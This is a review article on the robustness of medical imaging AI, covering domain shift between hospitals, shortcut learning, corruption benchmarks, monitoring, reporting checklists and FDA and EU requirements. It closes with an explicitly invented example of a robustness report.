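The calculation counts all errors equally, but an attacker may target particular patients. A hospital treating somebody with powerful enemies might accept a less accurate model for that patient, or have a second radiologist compare the scan with earlier ones.

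Hasan and colleagues also recommend cryptographic checks on the data, such as a digital signature from the scanner, which does not reduce the model's accuracy. A signature would not stop a dishonest dermatologist from altering a photograph before it is signed.

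## How much accuracy is lost between hospitals when nobody attacks?

A model can do worse at a new hospital than in its developer's tests even if nobody has tampered with it. The new hospital has different scanners, patients and practices, and the model may depend on how things were done at the hospital where it was trained. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on "domain shift", and every hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere faces some of it.

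### Images, patients and misleading cues

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*x*), changes, but the relation between image and diagnosis, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. A new scanner can cause this by making the same tissue look slightly different. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol were tested on scans from another, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average.

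In prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common (P(*y*) changes) but looks the same in those who have it (P(*x* | *y*) does not change). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label. They also tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. At each site they set the threshold to catch 95% of cases. About 48% of the model's flags were correct at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.4% at NIH.

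The model was also worse at recognising healthy lungs at NIH, where its specificity was 18% instead of 43%. But even at 43%, only about 2% of its flags at NIH would have been correct, so the rarity of pneumonia there accounts for nearly all of the fall in the share of correct flags.

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, many NIH X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax also show the chest tube inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube, and might then miss patients in an emergency department who had not yet been treated.

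### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both together, then tested each model on patients who were not in its training data.

The NIH model had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Both models also did slightly worse in Indiana than at their own hospitals, but the Indiana data contained only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to show whether the difference was real.

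The model trained on both hospitals' data looked much better on a test set that mixed X-rays from the two, with an AUC of 0.931. But its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The high score came from mixing the two hospitals' data. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, a program can usually rank them correctly just by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that scored patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

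A network can learn the same rule if it can tell the hospitals apart, and telling them apart turned out to be easy. A network trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right helped, but the network did not need them, because it could identify the hospital from most regions of an image. Another network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers later discovered that the two used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

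To test whether models exploit such differences, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital differed between sets.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
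| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models that scored highest in internal tests scored lowest in Indiana, so a developer who compared the five using only internal tests would have chosen the worst one for a new hospital.

The experiment doesn't explain every loss of accuracy between the hospitals. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used. Some of the apparent errors at a new hospital may therefore reflect differences in how the sites labelled pneumonia.

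### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the film, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected mainly from figures in scientific papers, with negative ones from the NIH collection. A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, seemed much safer because the same research team had published both its positive and negative images. The models did well on new images from the dataset they had trained on. But a model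 trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish one, and models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did models tested only on positive patients whose X-rays had looked abnormal to a radiologist. Maps of the regions that most influenced the model often highlighted the markers for left and right. When the researchers moved a marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, a roughly millionfold increase in the odds. Swapping random patches of the same size seldom had such a large effect.

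They also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut if the same cue works at both hospitals. If both hospitals X-rayed their sickest patients from the front and everyone else from behind, a model that recognised only the direction of the X-ray would appear to detect disease at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise this direction and the patient's sex in images from new hospitals.

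Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as a letter in the corner of an image, that a detector of sharpness would miss.

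### How often do models lose accuracy, and how much?

The largest count comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms, published between 2015 and April 2021:

| Change on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Any loss | 70 (81%) |
| Loss of at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 42 (49%) |
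| Loss of at least 0.10 | 21 (24%) |

Even if moving to a new hospital made no difference, chance alone would lower about half of the results, so the share with any loss overstates the problem. Losses of 0.10 or more are harder to explain by chance, although external datasets were typically small and the studies used different measures of performance. Yu and colleagues also caution that publication bias may have affected the sample, and that a model may do better on external data because data leaked between the datasets or the external test set was unrepresentative. None of the study characteristics they examined predicted which algorithms would lose the most performance, so a hospital could not have used them to avoid those algorithms.

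A newer review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), found smaller losses but rests on much less evidence. It included six studies of CT and MRI, and the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The review reports that specificity often fell more than sensitivity, but this depends on one study. Four studies gave specificity at both sites. It rose in two and fell by one percentage point in another. In the fourth, the specificity of a model that detects neck fractures fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on older patients, while its sensitivity barely changed. That drop would raise false alarms from 60 to 300 per 1,000 patients without a fracture.

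The type of data may matter more than the average loss suggests. In a September 2026 review, *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, one brain-scan model was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in India. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. Recordings vary with language, accent and microphone, so a larger loss is unsurprising, but other speech models in the review lost less.

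*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review on age-related eye disease, found a sensitivity of 91% in studies that did external validation and 90% in studies that did not. The two groups tested different models, so these figures do not show that the models kept their accuracy on external data. An earlier analysis, *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones, but that comparison has the same weakness.

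### How many studies check at all?

All these losses were measured on the minority of models that were tested elsewhere. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals for articles on machine learning published from 2010 to 2023. Of 6,459 articles, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation, 232 of them from the last five years. The share ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health*.

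The 3.7% is a rough estimate because Marconi and Cabitza counted search results from titles, abstracts and keywords instead of reading the articles. Their search would miss a study that described its external test only in the main text, and their total includes articles that had no model to validate. Reviewers who read the papers found higher but still low shares. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* (Arun, Grosheva and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at about 10% of 239 papers on lung cancer. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (October 2026) put it at 18.8% and found that none of the studies had tested robustness to noise or domain shift.

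External tests can also be weak. Arun and colleagues judged that 86% of the external studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias because of their patient selection or study design. Some tested as few as 20 samples, and none was a completed randomised trial or prospective study.

Marconi and Cabitza also looked for studies that measured uncertainty and found 17 (0.3%). They searched for phrases such as "uncertainty quantification", so an article that only gave confidence intervals would not count. They want journals to accept only studies that include external validation and report uncertainty for every estimate of performance.

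A confidence interval reflects how many patients were in the test, not whether they resemble the patients a hospital will see. Zech and colleagues' combined model had an internal AUC of 0.931 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.936). The interval was narrow because the test set was large, but the model's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, far below that range.

### Simulated damage and real scanners

Collecting labelled images from many hospitals is slow, so researchers also simulate some of the differences. To build a corruption benchmark, they take a test set with known answers and make damaged copies of every image. Each type of damage, such as blur, noise or low contrast, comes in several degrees of severity. If *E*(*c*, *s*) is the model's error rate under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the usual summary is the average over all *C* corruptions and *S* severities:

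mean corruption error = (1 ÷ *CS*) · Σ *E*(*c*, *s*).

MedMNIST-C, a 2024 benchmark, adds artificial damage to images from 12 public medical collections. It matches the damage to the type of image, adding air bubbles and stain deposits to microscope slides, for instance.

The advantage of this method is that the patients and diagnoses stay the same, so any extra errors must come from the damage. But the benchmark therefore leaves out much of what changes between hospitals. Blurring an X-ray does not change how common pneumonia is. Nor does it remove a metal token that identifies the hospital, so a model that relied on the token could still get an excellent score.

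Pathologists have a more realistic alternative, because they can stain and scan the same piece of tissue repeatedly. The public PLISM dataset contains 46 types of human tissue prepared with 13 staining methods and scanned on seven machines, giving 91 combinations of stain and scanner.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduced another benchmark, PathoROB, to measure how strongly foundation models respond to laboratory procedures and scanners instead of biology. Its slides come from 34 medical centres and cover 28 biological classes, such as types of tissue and cancer (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026).

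PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, compares each square of tissue with the squares whose features are most similar to its own. It counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital (*SO*) and neighbours of another class from the same hospital (*OS*):

robustness index = *SO* ÷ (*SO* + *OS*).

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models using an index that is near 1 when a model groups tissue by biology and near 0 when it groups tissue by hospital. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and those trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the colours and correcting the features for hospital differences, even together, did not remove the loss of performance between centres.

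An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other cancers from the same hospital. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a clearly malignant sample that a model classified as healthy because the sample's hospital had supplied almost only healthy tissue.

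*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on sarcomas, a rare and varied group of cancers, under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models still performed well, especially when the final classifier's training data included a few slides with varied staining.

Developers can also retrain the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) introduced SPECTRA, which shows the model the same spot of tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. It trains the model to give the two images similar features while keeping the features of different spots distinct. The method raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2, the weakest, and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, the strongest.

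The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its scores probably overstate the method's benefit. Tests not used for that decision give better evidence. Average AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks rose for every model. The models also became better at finding the same spot of tissue among 256 candidates when the stains or scanners were new to them, though the spots themselves had been in the training data. On another set of benchmarks, the predicted probabilities of several models became less reliable.

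The index can rise without diagnoses becoming more accurate. On PathoROB's own data, the average accuracy of a simple classifier that copies the nearest neighbours changed by no more than half a percentage point. For example, if 70 of a sample's 100 nearest neighbours share both its class and its hospital, 10 share only its class, 10 share only its hospital and 10 share neither, the index is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If retraining replaces 30 of the 70 with neighbours of the same class from other hospitals, the index rises to 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8, but 80 of the 100 neighbours still have the right class. The change would help mainly where the training data link a hospital with a diagnosis, as in the malignant sample that a model classified as healthy.

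### Would a hospital notice?

Out-of-distribution detection software checks whether a new image resembles the training data before anyone relies on the diagnosis. A simple version measures the distance between the new image's features and those of the nearest training images. The developer sets a limit that, for example, 99% of familiar images fall within, and the software warns the user about any image beyond it.

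Zech and colleagues' results suggest that software could easily recognise X-rays from another hospital, but that this would be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses there. The NIH model lost 0.055 of AUC at Mount Sinai and about 0.025 in Indiana, where the drop could be due to chance. X-rays from both places were easy to tell from NIH ones, so a detector might give the same warning at each.

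Other harmful shifts would not trigger an alarm. In a pure prevalence shift, every image still resembles the training data. A shortcut can even make an image resemble the training data more closely, as when an X-ray shows the expected chest tube.

Monitoring after deployment covers many patients together, so it can catch some problems that checks on single images miss. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the share of patients with the disease falls from 10% to 1%. The model will then flag 5.9% of patients instead of 13.5%. A hospital could see this drop without knowing any diagnoses, and it would be a sign that the flags had become less reliable.

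The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to detect a fall in sensitivity. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 69 patients who have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, the hospital would have to check the diagnoses of about 6,900 patients. It also has to choose the right measure. The SPECTRA paper cites a controlled experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. The AUC remained largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

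*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology* describes continuous monitoring as a way to detect unfamiliar data and declining performance. Balendran and colleagues compare it to monitoring drugs for side effects, which governments introduced after thalidomide. The comparison is a good argument for monitoring models in use, but it does not show that current monitors catch harmful shifts in time. Drug monitoring relies on somebody noticing and reporting an injury, but a missed nodule may go unnoticed for years.

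Domain shift is also a problem for models that report their own uncertainty. Conformal prediction, one of the methods Marconi and Cabitza recommend, gives a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The standard guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those used to set up the method, which may not be true at another hospital.

### Does training against attacks help?

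Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small changes to an image, so it might also teach the model to ignore small differences between hospitals. In the weighted-sum model, it pushed the weight of a pixel with only a faint difference towards zero. It could do the same to the weight of a pixel that image compression makes two grey levels brighter at one hospital. Zech and colleagues found signs of the source hospital throughout the image, and some may be this faint.

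But a metal token may be 200 grey levels brighter than the area around it. An attacker limited to four levels can barely change it, so adversarial training does not train the model to stop using it. This training also does not correct for a change in how common a disease is.

A model's resistance to attack suggests that it also tolerates some random noise, but in Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, adversarial training alone did not protect the model's probabilities against changes in contrast. Neither finding shows how a model would perform at a new hospital, where several things change at once.

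Domain-adversarial training differs from adversarial training in that it targets differences between hospitals directly. A second network learns to predict the hospital from the model's features, while the model learns features that prevent this. DeGrave and colleagues point out that such methods cannot work when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the diagnosis.

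A model that resists differences between hospitals can still be vulnerable to attack. Virchow2 had the highest robustness index of the seven models in the SPECTRA experiments before any retraining, but the universal pattern that Wang, Yang and colleagues designed on another model still made Virchow2 misclassify most images.

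## What do reporting standards and regulators ask for?

Reporting standards are agreed checklists of what a study must disclose. Researchers and journals use them to make studies easier to judge and repeat. Regulators have more power because they can keep a device off the market.

A rule about robustness may require a developer to disclose whether it ran a test, to run the test, or to achieve a certain result. A completed reporting checklist shows only that the researchers disclosed what they did.

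### A checklist for each kind of study

Six checklists matter most for diagnostic AI. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list them by the kind of study each one covers:

| Checklist | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| CLAIM (updated 2024) | Research on AI for medical imaging |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses a condition |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or evaluation of a model that predicts a diagnosis or a future outcome |
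| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use of a decision support system in the clinic, including safety and human factors |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The written plan, or protocol, for a clinical trial |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The report of a finished clinical trial |

Some studies need more than one reporting guideline. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiments, for example, would come under both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI. STARD-AI is for studies like the one in Mardin that compared an X-ray system with CT.

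STARD-AI is the reporting guideline that best fits most claims about diagnostic models, but it was not published until September 2025 (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for STARD-AI, had pointed out that researchers published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without an AI-specific guideline to follow.

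Experts choose a checklist's items by voting, so the checklist reflects what they agreed was important. For CONSORT-AI, 103 people answered the first survey, and an item needed 80% of the votes at a final meeting. The experts had few examples to work from. When the organisers searched the US trial registry in May 2019, only seven of the 316 AI trials they found had published results.

None of the six is designed for experiments that attack a model. A team that repeated Finlayson and colleagues' attack on a chest X-ray model could follow CLAIM in full without stating how much the attacker could change each pixel.

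### What the items cover

The table lists the items most closely related to robustness in the four checklists that apply to building a model, evaluating it and testing it in a trial.

| Checklist | Poor or changed inputs | Other hospitals | Failures | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Item 12: missing data. Item 30: robustness or sensitivity analysis | Item 33: external test data, or a justification for having none | Item 39: analysis of incorrect results | No item |
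| TRIPOD+AI | Item 11: missing data. Item 27a: handling poor or unavailable inputs in use | Items 12d and 23b: differences in performance between hospitals, if examined. Item 16: differences between development and evaluation data | No separate item. Item 23a: performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals | No item |
| SPIRIT-AI | Item 10(ii): minimum requirements for inputs. Item 11a(iii): plan for poor or missing inputs | Item 6a(ii): existing evidence, including external validation | Item 22: plan to analyse errors, or a reason for having none | No item |
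| CONSORT-AI | Item 4a(ii): minimum requirements for inputs. Item 5(iii): how the team handled poor or missing inputs | Item 4b: how each site installed the system, including any changes to the algorithm | Item 19: results of any error analysis, or a reason for having none | No item |

CLAIM is the only one of the four with an item called robustness, but the item is narrower than its name suggests. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, explain in one sentence that researchers should analyse the model's robustness or sensitivity to "various assumptions or initial conditions". A team could meet that by training the model five times from different random starting points and reporting that the AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.91. That would show robustness to the developer's choices, one of the eight concepts that Balendran and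 colleagues identified, but not to a blurred X-ray or a new scanner. Other teams may test blur and noise under the same item, so readers can't tell from a tick beside it which kind of robustness a team examined.

Other CLAIM items are more useful to a hospital checking whether a model will suit its equipment, because the hospital can compare the reported details with its own practice. Item 13, new in 2024, covers the image acquisition protocol, including the scanner's manufacturer, the slice thickness and the resolution. Item 9 covers the steps that prepare an image for the model.

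CLAIM also discourages the word "validation". Machine learning engineers often use it for data that help to tune a model, while doctors may take it to mean that the model has been shown to be correct. Tejani and colleagues recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. A model that works at three hospitals may still fail at a fourth, and Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". They prefer the term "evaluation".

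TRIPOD+AI is the most helpful of the four for spotting domain shift. Under item 20c, researchers who evaluate a model compare the patients in their data with those in the development data, including how many had the condition. In the pneumonia experiments, this comparison would have shown that pneumonia was far rarer in one collection of X-rays than in the other, so a reader would have expected a larger share of the flags in that collection to be wrong. But item 23b covers differences in performance between hospitals only "if examined", so it requires nothing from a team that never looked for them.

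### Poor scans in a clinical trial

A trial can make a system look robust by leaving out the scans it can't handle. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI therefore separate the eligibility criteria for patients from those for their data. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a patient who is eligible because they can lie flat for a CT scan, but whose scan is too poor for the AI system to use. The trial report should count this as an exclusion based on the data. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* argues that this separation lets readers distinguish systems that only work in ideal conditions from more robust ones.

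Leaving out rejected scans can make a system's sensitivity look much higher. Suppose 1,000 patients in a trial have the disease, and the system rejects the scans of 100 of them. It finds the disease in 810 of the other 900, a sensitivity of 90%. If nobody repeats the rejected scans or reads them by hand, the system has found the disease in only 81% of the 1,000 patients.

In its original wording, the item on poor or missing inputs got 77% of the experts' votes for CONSORT-AI and 73% for SPIRIT-AI, below the 80% it needed. After a long discussion and a rewrite, it passed both with 97%.

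Both checklists also cover the algorithm's version. The trial report should state whether the version changed during the trial, which matters for language models that a supplier can update without the hospital's involvement. The experts discussed systems that keep learning from new data while in use, but left them out because they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare.

### Attack appears only in the discussion

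The experts behind the two trial checklists knew about adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues write that changes to an image that are invisible to people, or look random, may completely change the diagnostic output, and they cite Finlayson and colleagues' article in *Science*. The companion paper on SPIRIT-AI, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, makes the same point. This concern led to an item on analysing errors in both checklists, and also to the item on existing evidence in SPIRIT-AI.

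Error analysis is valuable, but it's a poor way to find out whether a model can resist attack, because it covers only the errors that happen during the trial. If nobody attacks the system in that time, the analysis will contain no attacks, even if attacking it would have been easy.

The CLAIM item closest to security is number 11, on removing information that could identify patients. This protects patients if someone reads their records directly, but not against membership inference, in which an attacker uses the finished model to infer whether a patient's data was used to train it.

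DECIDE-AI deals with the people around a model during the period when clinicians first use it with patients. The copy in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* lists 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) argues that researchers should record how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, and should not wait to establish its accuracy first. Studies of attacks have rarely measured whether a clinician would catch the resulting error, and such records would help fill that gap.

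### A study can comply and still fail

CLAIM's item on external testing shows how far apart disclosure and performance can be. Consider three teams with similar models:

- One team tests its model only at its own hospital, writes that it had no access to other data, and explains why.
- Another tests at five other hospitals and finds that the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.60.
- A third tests at the same five hospitals and finds that the AUC stays at 0.94.

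All three have reported what CLAIM's guidance on external testing calls for, but only the last has a model another hospital should consider buying.

Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report research and "does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a prediction model", and they warn against using it to appraise quality. Tejani and colleagues note that some researchers have used CLAIM as a scoring system, although it was not designed for that. It is a mistake to treat a high checklist score as evidence that a model is robust.

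### How well do researchers comply?

The best evidence on compliance comes from Koçak and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They collected other researchers' reviews that had checked published studies against the 42-item 2020 version of CLAIM. Fifteen of these reviews, covering 421 studies, gave results for each item.

The median study reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and about one in ten reported less than half. Eleven items were missing from at least half of the studies they applied to. These included failure analysis, measures of statistical uncertainty, how missing data were handled, and patient characteristics for each part of the dataset. A hospital needs all four to judge whether a model will work for its own patients.

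Robustness analysis was not among the eleven, so at least half of the studies to which it applied reported one. The item is so broad that this figure doesn't show how many teams tested damaged images, let alone attacks. The reviewers' judgements are also uncertain. More than one person scored the studies in 28 of the 33 reviews in the wider analysis, but only three of those 28 measured how well the scorers agreed.

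Compliance was higher after the CLAIM checklist came out in 2020 than before, but it did not rise significantly with each later year. Reporting of how images were prepared for the model became less common. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the checklist or a general improvement in the field led to the better reporting after 2020.

Studies can score well overall on a reporting checklist and still omit the items that matter most for robustness. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of models that look for inflammation around dental implants, the studies met 73.3% of CLAIM's items on average, but none had done external validation and few reported robustness analyses. *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery* (2025) gives an average score of 35.65 out of 44, counting items that didn't apply as met, but 34 studies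 left out failure analysis and 30 left out external testing.

*AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* scored 325 studies and found that they met 98% of the reporting requirements for the title and abstract, but averaged only 19.8 of the 38 points for methods. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* (2023) found that only about 3% of papers in brain tumour research accounted for failures with a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong answers like the one for the Mardin system.

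Readers interested in robustness should therefore check each item on external testing, uncertainty and failures rather than the total.

### Building a model and judging bias

Two documents from 2025 often appear beside the checklists but have different purposes. One of them, FUTURE-AI, is guidance on how to build and deploy trustworthy medical AI. Its six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, and it sets separate expectations for research tools and for tools ready for use with patients. For robustness, developers should anticipate how real data will vary, train on data that reflect this variation, and test the model against it. This goes beyond disclosure because developers who follow the guidance have to run the test.

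Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to assess the risk of bias in a prediction model study and whether the study applies to their own question. It covers participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis (*Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, 2026). Its developers planned it together with the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI in a 2021 protocol, *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, because good reporting and good methods are separate matters.

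The early COVID-19 models show why both full reporting and a check for bias are necessary. A study that openly reported taking its positive and negative X-rays from different sources would be fully transparent about them but still at high risk of bias. Reviewers can use PROBAST+AI to catch this problem. None of its four areas covers security, so a rating of low risk of bias is not evidence that a model can withstand attack.

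### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market diagnostic software as a medical device. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers a product from design to use. The draft advises companies to describe the model and its data, test the model on data that represent the intended patients, report subgroup results with uncertainty estimates, and plan how to monitor performance after release.

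Unlike the four checklists in the table, the FDA's draft has a cybersecurity section that names attacks on the model itself, including data poisoning, evasion, and model inversion. A company that followed it would have to consider who might alter an X-ray or corrupt the training data, and explain what it had done about the risk.

FDA guidance, whether draft or final, is a recommendation. A company may meet the legal requirements in another way, and the agency judges each device by its intended use.

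The FDA also has guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices in general, finalised in 2023 and updated in June 2025. It recommends a threat model for the whole system, an assessment of security risks, and tests in which specialists try to break in. Since 2023, the law has required companies to submit a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities and a list of software components when they apply to market a device that contains software and can connect to the internet.

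A penetration test can show whether an intruder could reach the image archive, but the company also has to attack the model to find out whether an altered X-ray would fool it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body has to assess the device before sale.

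The article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It separately requires them to resist outsiders who try to change their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

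Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested and that users can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A hospital could use this information to compare products, provided manufacturers tested the same kinds of change.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended text before planning for either date. In the meantime, the EU's existing medical device rules already require software to perform reliably and manufacturers to set minimum security measures, including protection against unauthorised access.

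### What technical standards add

Laws that require "appropriate" robustness leave open how to measure it. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, offers methods. Its first part, from 2021, sorts them into three groups:

- **Statistical methods** measure performance over many test cases, as the mean corruption error does.
- **Formal methods** use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Certified robustness is an example.
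- **Empirical methods** rely on trials and on people's judgement of how the system behaved.

The second part, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. The user has to define the range of inputs and the property that should hold across that range, much as in the causal definition of robustness.

The NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It includes poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection as well as evasion. A hospital and a vendor can use it to agree on what "black-box attack" means. It is voluntary and can help a company decide which tests to run, but a company can't pass or fail it.

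### Why nobody has set a pass mark

None of these documents sets a general numerical threshold for robustness. A single threshold would not suit every condition, since a fall of five percentage points in sensitivity might be tolerable when detecting a harmless cyst but unacceptable when detecting a collapsed lung.

The same L2 distance also covers a smaller change per pixel on larger images. In the smoothing example, a guaranteed distance of 0.32 covered about a third of a grey level per pixel. On the Munich system's much larger images, it would cover only about a twelfth of a grey level. A law that demanded a certified radius of 0.32 would therefore require much less of the Munich system than of a system that uses smaller images.

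Without a general threshold, a developer can decide that a test result is acceptable after seeing it. Developers can prevent this by setting the tolerance for a particular device before testing and having clinicians explain why that much loss of performance would be safe. A regulator or hospital can dispute that explanation more easily than a bare claim that the device is "robust".

### A model robustness report

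The following example shows what a usable report could contain. The device and all the figures are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device | Version 3.2 of a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays, with a noise filter and a fixed decision threshold |
| Tolerance, set before testing | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 80% under every condition |
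| Data source | 1,224 consecutive emergency patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, at two hospitals that supplied no training data. One X-ray per patient, with CT as the correct answer |
| Rejected inputs | The software rejected 24 X-rays, four of them from patients with pneumothorax |
| Threat model | Someone who can edit files in the archive wants a pneumothorax to go unreported. They know the model's parameters and the filter, but cannot change the CT scan or the final report |
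| Budget | Up to 2 of 255 grey levels per pixel, saved as whole grey levels |
| Clinical meaning of the budget | Two radiologists read 100 X-rays before and after alteration, in random order and without knowing which were altered. Their joint diagnosis stayed the same for 98 |
| Attacks | Random noise; images designed on a public network; PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts, ignoring the filter; the same attack adapted to the filter |

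The adaptive attack is essential because the attacker in this threat model knows about the filter. The radiologists' check shows that changes within the budget rarely alter what a doctor would diagnose.

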